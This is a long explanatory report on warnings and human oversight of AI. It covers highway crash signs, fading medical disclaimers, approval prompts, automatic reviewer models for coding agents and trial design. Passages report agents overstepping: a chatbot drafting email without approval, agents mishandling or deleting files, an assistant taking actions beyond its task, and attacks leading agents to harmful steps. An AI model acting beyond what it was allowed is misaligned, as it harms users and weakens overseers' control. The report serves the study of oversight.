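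The version published in *Science* in 2022 reports 1.52% more crashes within 5 km after a sign during campaign weeks, and 1.35% more within 10 km. These figures understate the effect of the message because traffic warnings took priority and many signs showed the count for only part of the week. The working paper found that a campaign week raised the share of time a sign showed the count by about 30 percentage points. Dividing 1.35% by 0.30 gives 4.5%, the estimated rise in crashes while a sign shows the count.

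Hall and Madsen compare this with raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 mph. They calculate that the signs caused about 2,600 extra crashes and 16 deaths a year in Texas. Fatal crashes were too rare for them to measure a change, so they estimated the deaths by assuming that fatal crashes rose by the same percentage as other crashes.

#### The distraction explanation

The researchers think the message took up attention that drivers needed for the traffic. Several patterns support this:

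- Crashes rose more when the number on the sign was larger, and fell when it was in the lowest quarter of its range.
- The effect dropped by 11 percentage points between January, when signs showed the previous year's total, and February, when the count started again.
- The increase was larger on complicated stretches of road, where drivers already had more to deal with.
- Crashes between vehicles increased, but crashes involving a single vehicle did not. Hall and Madsen take this as a sign of small lapses, such as drifting out of a lane.

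The February drop is the most persuasive evidence, because the effort of reading a sign can't easily explain it. *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers* (Hall and Madsen, 2022) also reports that crashes did not increase on the roads leading up to signs, which suggests that campaign weeks were not simply more dangerous.

Some details fit less well. Crashes were 5.9% higher on the Sunday before the campaign week officially began, when only 7–8% of signs displayed the count, according to the available records. Hall and Madsen believe the records miss some signs that came on early, but campaign weeks may also have differed from other weeks in some other way. They also found about 2% more crashes statewide in campaign weeks, but almost all of that difference arises because the same weeks had been unusually safe before the campaign.

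#### Replies and evidence from other states

The Texas department replied that there were "too many unknowns to draw any firm conclusions", including the assumptions about driver psychology, and that it had not shown death counts for quite some time. *How safe are the electronic safety signs on Texas highways?* (2022) quotes the reply and notes that in early 2021 the Federal Highway Administration had discouraged putting such statistics on signs.

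Studies elsewhere didn't find the same harm. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Avoid Using Safety-Related Message Content on Dynamic Message Signs* (2022) reports that a Michigan State University team found no statistically significant effect of safety messages on crash rates. *Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021) found no significant difference in crashes in Virginia between safety messages and ordinary ones such as travel times. But it estimated that signs that switched between several pages of text slowed traffic by 2–4% and caused about 1,875 extra crashes a year. The effort of reading a sign can apparently do harm regardless of the message.

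Virginia's safety messages were mostly slogans like "Click It or Ticket", which are less shocking than a death toll, so the two results are compatible. The studies leave the size of the Texas effect uncertain and give no reason to expect that true and vivid reminders of the stakes will make people safer. They do give good reason to think that such reminders can do harm when they reach people during a demanding task.

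More specific messages have worked better. Hall and Madsen cite research in which signs about fog or slippery roads slowed drivers down. "Slippery road ahead" identifies a nearby danger and implies a response, whereas a death count worries drivers without telling them what to do. Similarly, an assistant would help a parent more by saying "Check that the bottle says 120 mg per 5 ml" than by warning that "Dosing errors can be fatal." A shocking message is less dangerous for most people reading a chatbot's answer than for someone driving at 70 mph, because they can stop to think. But someone following first-aid instructions in an emergency is in much the same position as the driver.

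### The decline of medical disclaimers

Some medical answers from AI models used to include a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor and could not replace one, which gave users some indication of the stakes. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often these disclaimers appeared. They put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and early 2025. They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer unless the answer also stated the model's own limits.

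The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is less certain than the decline. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added no disclaimers.

Even in 2022, the disclaimers were a poor guide to the stakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Across all the models, drug questions also had the lowest disclaimer rate, at 2.5%. A user who took a missing disclaimer as a sign of low stakes would have been badly misled about medicines.

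Disclaimers on medical images matched the stakes better. Models added them more often to images of pneumonia, malignant skin conditions and suspicious mammograms than to healthy or benign ones. But a model that misses a tumour is likely to omit the disclaimer too, because it has read the image as healthy or benign, and that is when the patient most needs the warning. Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of image responses with disclaimers fell to 1.05% in 2025. That figure looks too low, because the rates they give for the four individual models average about 10%, almost all of it from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

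The 0.97% is not a reliable figure for the assistants of late 2026, because newer models have replaced all the ones the researchers tested, and the tests used developer connections instead of the apps most people use. IatroBench (2026) suggests that some newer models still respond cautiously to patients. These models refer patients to a professional, which Sharma and colleagues would not have counted as a disclaimer.

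The decline in disclaimers matters only if they changed what people did, which Sharma and colleagues did not test. The closest evidence gives little reason to think they did, since the warning icon in the Penn State experiment had no effect on its own and the *Safety Nudges* warnings worked best when they were specific. Users may not have lost much, because a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" doesn't identify the possible mistake or the harm it could do.

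Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the case is. The second recommendation is more promising, because when every answer has a disclaimer, users can tell only from the wording which cases are serious.

### Calibrated friction

Karnatak and colleagues propose *calibrated friction*, which varies the user's effort with both error risk and stakes. The interface shows an answer without interruption when the evidence is strong and the stakes are low. It adds a step when the evidence is thin or conflicting, or when the consequences are serious. For example, it might mark a doubtful claim, show that two sources disagree, prompt the user to open a source, or require confirmation before a high-stakes action.

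They argue that the friction should depend on evidence, such as the quality of the retrieved sources and whether they agree, not on the model's stated confidence. They reason that an attentive user can still be looking at the wrong thing. If a confidence score is too high, a pause that makes people study the score will reinforce the mistake. The reasoning diagram described earlier had a similar problem, because people who saw it checked outside sources less.

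The proposal doesn't include a formula, but the checking rule can supply one. In this table, which uses invented figures, a check catches 80% of errors:

| | Low stakes: an error costs $10 | High stakes: an error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error risk: 1%** | A check is worth $0.08. Give the answer with no warning or extra step. | A check is worth $80. Ask for one quick, specific check before the user acts. |
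| **High error risk: 20%** | A check is worth $1.60. Mark the doubtful part and let the user carry on. | A check is worth $1,600. Explain the doubt, pause any action and direct the user to an independent source or a qualified person. |

A dinner suggestion belongs in the top left, and the name of a minor film character belongs in the bottom left. A small mark is enough for the name because few people would spend even a minute looking it up.

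When a parent asks an AI for the standard dose of a common painkiller, the stakes are high, but the answer is almost certainly correct. A long warning would waste the parent's time, but comparing the answer with the bottle takes a few seconds. The interface has to suggest that check whenever the stakes are high, even if the confidence score is also high, because the AI will sometimes be confident and wrong.

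An example in the bottom right might be a rarely used drug for a baby, with two leaflets that give different doses. The interface shouldn't present either dose as ready to use. It should still explain what the leaflets agree on and where to get a decision quickly, since a referral alone gave the IatroBench patients nothing to act on.

With these figures, checking a safe-looking answer with high stakes is worth 50 times as much as checking a doubtful one with low stakes, because stakes vary much more than error risk. Raising the chance of error from 0.5% to 50% multiplies the expected loss by 100, while going from the spoiled dinner to the wrong dose in the first section multiplied it by 4,000. Even a rough idea of the stakes can therefore be more useful than a precise confidence score, although it is harder to get.

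Keeping low-stakes answers free of friction may also help people take the high-stakes ones seriously. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA, an AI research tool for policy and development work. When it drew on only about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users thought it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to treat a refusal as a sign that the evidence was missing. The tool had also become much more useful by then, which may partly explain the change.

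Karnatak and colleagues propose calibrated friction but report no experiment on it, and the responses in the table are also untested. A fair test would give two groups of users the same amount of friction. One group would get it according to error risk and stakes, and the other at random. If the first group didn't prevent more harm, targeting would have no advantage over random placement. A third group with no friction would show whether either version prevented enough harm to justify the time it took.

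The test would need to include confident errors and questions whose stakes the software gets wrong, because any targeting looks good when the estimates are perfect. Researchers should also count the errors people miss in answers shown without friction. Users might come to assume that these answers are safe, as some of the Iowa drivers may have assumed they were safe when they saw the full green bar. They would then catch fewer of those errors than people who had never seen any friction, and a dangerous question that the software had classed as trivial would get less scrutiny than it does now.

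## Approval prompts and warnings that people stop reading

An AI agent can book a flight or delete a folder itself, so the user no longer has a natural pause between reading an answer and acting on it. Developers have tried to restore that pause with *approval prompts*, in which the agent shows the planned action and waits for a yes or no. Users could stop many errors before they caused harm if they read every prompt carefully, but they say yes almost every time, and some developers now have software answer most of the prompts instead.

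### What happens at an approval prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer. In Manual mode, it asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. For some commands, the prompt also offers to switch the session to a mode with far fewer prompts, so a tired user can avoid most of the interruptions with one click.

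A no is harder to interpret than a yes, because it could mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users say which they mean. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control back to the user, who corrects the action's details before it runs (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026).

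Users can judge only what the prompt shows them, often just a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given them enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits every command in the script.

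Users also decide quickly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds each. That is long enough to read "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", but not to open a script and work out what it does.

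AI products differ in when they ask for permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no such permission settings. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even under a setting called "Needs approval", where a user would reasonably expect a prompt.

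### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An attentive user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed actions were fine, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. A better test is whether people refuse an action that is clearly bad.

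Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command at an approval prompt. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

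We would expect this decline from *habituation*, the fading of a person's response to a repeated signal. But about five in six testers approved the command even early on, so habituation during the session can't be the main reason they approved it. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, and others may not have understood the command. They also had less to lose than usual, because the code wasn't theirs. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly.

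Yan's participants were more careful. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task they had given the assistant, and people who saw a prompt for every action approved 40% of those seven. Most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which would do little harm, but 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The prompts may have helped by describing each action in plain language, including any money or recipient involved. Participants probably also stayed alert because so many of the actions were unwanted, whereas a real agent would rarely overstep that often.

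Yan also tested whether people did better with rules they had set themselves. Before the day began, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. This group blocked fewer unwanted actions overall than the group that saw every prompt. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a settings page doesn't help much if people use it mostly to postpone decisions.

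Programmers admit to some of this inattention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool. But 76.6% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

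### Browser warnings and hospital alerts

People stopped reading warnings in web browsers and on hospital computers long before AI agents existed. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's. They clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, and a tenth of Firefox's.

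People evidently don't ignore all warnings, and design makes a large difference. Repetition may explain part of the gap between Firefox and Chrome, because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a particular site, while Chrome would warn them again.

Changing a warning's appearance can slow habituation, though it doesn't make the warning more accurate. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson et al., 2015) reports that, in brain scans, people's visual response to a warning dropped sharply by the second viewing, but dropped less if the warning looked different each time. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) reports a three-week study of phone users, who heeded warnings about risky app permissions less and less. The decline was smaller when the warnings varied in appearance.

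Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, such as when two drugs interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49–96% of these alerts. Many of the overrides were probably right, because a patient may already have taken both drugs safely for years.

Grading alerts by severity seems to help. In *Tiering drug–drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (2009), Paterno and colleagues compared a hospital whose software graded its alerts with one where every alert looked the same. Doctors could override moderate alerts at both hospitals, and they accepted 29% of them with grading and 10% without it. The most severe alerts are weaker evidence. Doctors accepted all of them with grading and 34% without it, but the grading software didn't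 let doctors override those alerts.

A warning that requires a specific response and is hard to override can prevent more errors, but it can also do more harm when it is wrong. In their randomised trial, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it hard to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can cause bleeding when the two are combined. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert and 13.5% without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

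### The arithmetic of rare errors

If errors are rare, most warnings are wrong even when the warning system is fairly accurate. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 contain errors, and the system flags 70% of the errors and 10% of the good outputs. It therefore flags 14 errors and 98 good outputs. Only one flag in eight is right, and six errors have no flag.

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

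**p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)**

where *p* is the chance of an error, *h* is the share of errors the flag catches and *f* is the share of good outputs it wrongly marks. Here is what happens as the AI improves but the flag stays the same:

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors flagged | Good outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Errors with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 1 in 2.3 | 30 |
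| 20 | 14 | 98 | 1 in 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 99.5 | 1 in 29 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 99.9 | 1 in 144 | 0.3 |

Between the first row and the last, errors fall by 99%, but flags fall only from 160 to about 101, and almost all of those 101 are false alarms. With a single error in 1,000 outputs, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.5% to keep one flag in eight correct.

Ignoring a flag can be sensible under the checking rule. Suppose a check costs $2 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If one flag in eight is right, a flagged output is worth checking when an error would cost more than $20. If only one in 144 is right, that threshold rises to about $360. It is therefore reasonable for users to learn to dismiss flags on trivial outputs, but the habit becomes expensive if they also dismiss a flag on a $5,000 payment.

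A prompt before every action covers every harmful action, but if one action in 1,000 is harmful, the other 999 prompts are false alarms. These prompts protect the user only if the user is still reading them when the harmful action comes up. Late in their sessions, the testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands. If other users do the same, a warning system that flags only 70% of dangerous commands would prevent more harm than constant prompts, as long as users acted on more than one in 14 of its correct flags.

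### Software that answers the prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with the flood of prompts by having a second AI model review actions in the user's place. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can edit certain files and run commands without asking. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happened to an illustrative 10,000 actions inside the company:

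- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went outside it and would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of these.
- The reviewer refused the other seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

Users still have to give some approvals themselves. For example, according to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex operates other programs on the computer, the user has to approve each app.

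Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for Claude Code on most subscription plans in August 2026 and is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer.

The same false-alarm problem applies to the reviewer, and Anthropic published error rates for its March version. A quick first pass wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Adding a slower second check of the blocked actions cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If 10 actions in 10,000 were harmful, about one block in 92 would be correct after the first pass, compared with one in six after both, but the second check would let through about one more harmful action. The miss rates are imprecise because they come from only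 52 real examples.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks to "clean up" a piece of work may not want the shared history overwritten. This suggests that the remaining prompts would be better used to check whether the user intended that particular consequence, because users often can't judge a command but do know what they meant.

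When an automatic reviewer misses something, the user sees nothing, a drawback that manual prompts don't have. The Iowa drivers likewise saw no warning in a silent failure. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users who stop approving each step may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run longer without approval but also interrupted it more often.

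### Prompts only for irreversible steps

Designers can also keep approval prompts but show fewer of them. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued for asking people to approve only higher-impact or uncertain actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes asking for approval when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. Users would then have more reason to read each prompt, because they would see one only when it mattered.

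Irreversible actions by AI agents may not be rare. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools that agents can use, such as ones for editing files or sending messages. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. The labels are drafts, and reversibility is hard to agree on. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were stricter.

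Waghmare and Sufi also applied several rules for when to ask for approval to recordings of agents at work. In 1,209 ordinary runs, a rule based on reversibility and possible data leaks would have triggered 1,904 prompts. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have triggered 1,895, so the more elaborate rule did not reduce the number of prompts. Prompting only for high-severity actions would have cut the total to 1,087. But among 29 runs in which an attack had led the agent to do something harmful, that rule would have triggered a prompt for the harmful action in only nine. The reversibility rule would have done so in all 29, though 11 of those depended on treating web access as a possible leak.

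Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions either. In Yan's study, a third group saw only the 10 actions that a model had referred to them. They spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 for the group that saw all 18, but they approved slightly more of the unwanted actions (46% compared with 40%). Reserving prompts for important steps is still sensible because it saves time, but each prompt has to show the user what is wrong.

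### Previews

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* says that prompts are uninformative partly because they show commands without the effects on files. A preview would correct this by showing what an action will do before it happens. Instead of displaying a delete command, the agent could list the 412 files it would delete, most recently edited first. A user who can't read code might still recognise this year's tax return in the list.

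*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a "dry run", in which the agent simulates its plan and shows the changes it predicts. This works well for files and spreadsheets, where the software can calculate the result exactly. It is less reliable when the action affects people or other companies' systems. For example, a preview can show an email's text and recipients, but not whether a recipient will forward it to a rival.

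Users may click through long previews without reading them, and even short, clear previews don't prevent every mistake. The people who let Yan's assistant delete the timesheet had read a plain description of what it would do. Previews help users understand an action, but users still have to remember why the file mattered.

### Undo

Undo takes no effort when the agent is right, and it can repair errors that neither the user nor the software predicted. It also lowers the loss *L* in the checking rule, so users can reasonably check less.

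According to Waghmare and Sufi, undo works only if someone has saved the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A change to a private document can meet all three conditions, but a public post fails the last one as soon as somebody reads it, even if the user deletes it a minute later.

Less obviously, undoing an agent's mistake can erase other people's work. Suppose an agent damages a shared report at 10 a.m., a colleague adds two pages at 11, and the user presses undo at noon. If the software restores the 9:59 version, the colleague's pages disappear. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this kind of loss with files and databases. Software that compared the versions could keep later changes to a separate paragraph, but it left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

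Only 27 of the 435 works on long-running agents surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) had any way to reverse what the agent had done. Even fewer could reverse effects outside the system, such as payments. Where undo is impossible, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises saying so clearly and offering the next best thing, such as a follow-up email. It would be even more useful to tell the user before the agent acts that the action can't be undone.

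Undo also requires someone to notice the error in time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained defects. They readily found the problem when a test visibly failed. When the defective code passed the available checks, they often missed the problem and were still highly confident, so they had no reason to undo anything.

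### Reviewing the whole plan

An agent can also present its whole plan for approval before it starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and proposes changes but normally can't edit the user's source code until the user approves the plan. The user can let the agent carry out the plan, approve each edit separately, or send it back to keep planning.

People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must come from what people are judging, since they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. The 39% rejection rate therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

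*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people on six everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Users could improve a flawed plan and fix mistakes as the agent carried it out. But plausible plans misled them into trusting wrong results, and on some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Their involvement also increased their mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions.

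A good plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. In a study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer, even though users could edit the plan and watch the agent work. In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

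The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The sample is small, but a well-organized account of an agent's work can evidently reassure people without helping them find the mistake.

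Checkpoints during the job can catch some of the errors that plan review misses. If each of 30 steps has a 2% chance of going wrong, and the errors are independent, there is a 45% chance of at least one error. If the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo nearly all the steps. A check every 10 steps would limit that to 10 steps, provided it catches the error.

*When Should Users Check?* works out where to place checkpoints by estimating the time people spend confirming, finding an error, correcting it and redoing the work. In an experiment with 48 people, 39 preferred the checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them.

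The model behind those checkpoints minimises time, so the harm a step could do doesn't affect where the checkpoints go. A payment might come at step 12 and the next check at step 20. A designer could add a check just before the payment, even if this slows the job slightly, and show the amount and recipient so the user can compare them with the bill.

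## Testing whether an interface keeps users alert

A designer who adds a check before every payment can easily count how many users click through it. It is harder to measure how many wrong payments the check stops, how many correct ones it blocks, and how much time it takes. Companies need this information because many depend on people to catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed AI systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

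### What to measure

No single number is enough, because an interface can improve one result by making another worse:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Share of wrong outputs that users accept | A user who rejects everything gets a perfect score |
| Underreliance | Share of right outputs that users reject or needlessly redo | A user who accepts everything gets a perfect score |
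| Harm let through | Total loss from the errors that users accept | It leaves out the cost of checking |
| Time | Minutes spent checking, waiting and redoing work | The fastest design may have no checks at all |
| Discrimination of users' confidence | How often users are surer of a right result than of a wrong one | Users may sense an error but have no way to fix it |

Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 outputs right. With one interface, users accept all 80 and also accept 16 of the 20 wrong ones. With another, they accept only 4 wrong outputs but reject 12 right ones. Users make 16 bad decisions either way, so both interfaces would get the same accuracy score. But the second would be better for drug doses, where accepting a wrong output is usually worse than rejecting a right one, while the first would be better for film trivia.

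Checking time should be measured separately from accuracy because systems that seem equally accurate can require very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Researchers should ask users how confident they are on only a random sample of tasks, because the question may itself make them think harder.

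### Trust ratings and self-reports

A questionnaire is much cheaper than any of these measurements. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. For example, people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

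A change in trust is also hard to interpret. If trust falls after a redesign, users may be rejecting more wrong answers, more right ones, or both. In the Iowa driving experiment, the group with the least information about the car's reliability trusted the car most.

Asking people how alert they were is no better, since drivers in the simulator studies hardly noticed that their situation awareness had dropped. Questionnaires are still useful for finding out whether people understand a display or are likely to switch it off.

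Records of what people did are better evidence, but a click on "reviewed" doesn't prove that the reviewer read the material. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a recorded human review may be little evidence that an organisation could have stopped a harmful decision. It recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often staff escalate problems, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change the outcome.

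### Measuring the AI's influence

Counting accepted errors doesn't show how many of them the AI caused, because some users would have made the same mistake alone. Many researchers therefore ask people to answer a question first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the four informative outcomes:

| First answer | AI's answer | User switches to the AI's answer | User keeps the first answer |
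|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Two scores summarise them. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of first-row cases in which the user switches, and *relative self-reliance* is the share of second-row cases in which the user doesn't. Suppose a nurse answers questions about doses. In 40 cases she is wrong at first and the AI is right, and she switches in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In 10 cases she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She usually accepts good advice but often fails to reject bad advice.

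These scores leave out every case in which the nurse and the AI agree from the start. If both choose the same wrong dose, the AI hasn't changed her mind, but the patient still gets the wrong dose. The scores are useful for measuring the AI's influence, but a safety test also has to count shared mistakes.

A bigger problem is that answering first is itself deliberate friction, and was one of the three forcing steps in the meal experiment. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure of this kind, so their participants may have been more alert than users of most products, who see the AI's answer straight away. Researchers can avoid this by having a separate group do the same tasks without AI to measure how often people make each mistake alone.

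For numerical answers, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure called *weight of advice*, which shows how far a person moves towards the AI's figure:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)**

If someone first estimates a repair bill at $400, then settles on $700 after seeing the AI's estimate of $800, their weight of advice is 0.75. Whether they relied on the AI too much depends on the true bill.

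Reliance is harder to measure in writing, where people may borrow an idea or a structure without copying any sentences. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about a short story and measured how closely their text matched the AI's suggestions in wording, structure, meaning and sentiment. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote text that was more similar to it. But the researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy and left out anything misleading, so the experiment measured borrowing rather than overreliance. They could have measured overreliance by putting a false claim about the plot in some suggestions and counting how many people repeated it.

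Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that the results of advice may take days or weeks to appear. Someone who follows an AI's plan for disputing a bill won't know by the end of a one-hour experiment whether the plan worked.

### Designing the trial

Most existing experiments do not closely resemble ordinary use. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that research on oversight is mostly conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A sound trial would randomly assign a product's users to different versions of its interface and observe them doing their normal work.

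#### Planting the errors

Researchers have to plant some errors, because they can't count the natural errors that nobody notices. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, including errors that pass the usual checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* attributes the missed defects in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues to participants running generic checks, which the defects passed, when they needed a test that would expose the particular fault.

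Some of the planted errors have to come without a warning. If the real system detects 70% of its errors, about 30% of the planted ones should appear with high confidence or no flag.

The errors should also be about as rare as they are in the real product, because frequent errors keep people alert. But a trial with rare errors needs many more tasks. Suppose high-stakes errors occur in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, and a new check raises the share users catch from 25% to 60%. By a standard statistical calculation, a trial needs about 30 such errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 15,000 tasks per group, or 15 people each doing 50 tasks a day for 20 working days.

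If the check raises the catch rate only to 35%, each group needs about 330 errors and 165,000 tasks. Both figures are minimums, since a few unusually careful people can account for many of the catches. A company with thousands of users could run a trial of this size, but a university team probably couldn't. A smaller trial can use a higher error rate than normal, as long as the researchers acknowledge that it probably overstates how alert people would be in normal use.

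#### Making the consequences real

Test participants should have something to lose from both errors and wasted time, as they do when the work is their own. Researchers must then prevent the errors they plant from doing harm. When Anthropic tested approval prompts, for example, the dangerous command it used would not have run even if the tester had approved it. A payment system could hold a planted wrong payment after the user approves it.

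Participants should agree beforehand to a trial that may include planted errors, even though knowing this may make them more careful. If the software corrects each planted error immediately, participants get feedback they wouldn't normally get, which may improve their later decisions. Researchers can delay the correction until the end of the trial if the error is in a payment that is never sent, but not if a parent could leave with a wrong dose. Medical trials therefore need invented patients or an independent check before anyone acts, which makes them less realistic.

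#### Running it for weeks

An effect measured in the first hour may come mostly from novelty. People respond less to warnings they see repeatedly, so the trial should last several weeks and compare the share of errors users catch at the start with the share they catch at the end. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies have looked at how reliance develops over time.

The researchers should also record why each error got through. According to Gaube and colleagues, catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it, and whether the available interventions work. If the interface never showed the payee's account number, training the staff won't help them spot a wrong one. If the staff spotted the wrong number but had no way to cancel the payment, a brighter warning wouldn't help.

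Designers have good reason to test an interface instead of assuming it will help. Of the studies in the review, seven reported that an intervention improved reliance, five that it worsened it, and six that it had no clear effect. Some of the negative results came from conditions such as harder tasks, which designers wouldn't introduce to improve reliance. But showing the AI's uncertainty, which designers recommend, was among the measures with no clear effect.

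### Comparing the costs

A designer can combine the catch rates and times from a trial into a total cost. In an invented example, a company's staff use an AI for 1,000 tasks. One hundred are high-stakes and contain 2 errors that would cost $5,000 each if missed. The other 900 are low-stakes and contain 18 errors that would cost $10 each. Staff catch 25% of errors unaided and 60% with a 20-second check. Their time costs $60 an hour, so each check costs about 33 cents.

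| Design | Average number of errors let through | Loss from errors | Cost of checks | Total |
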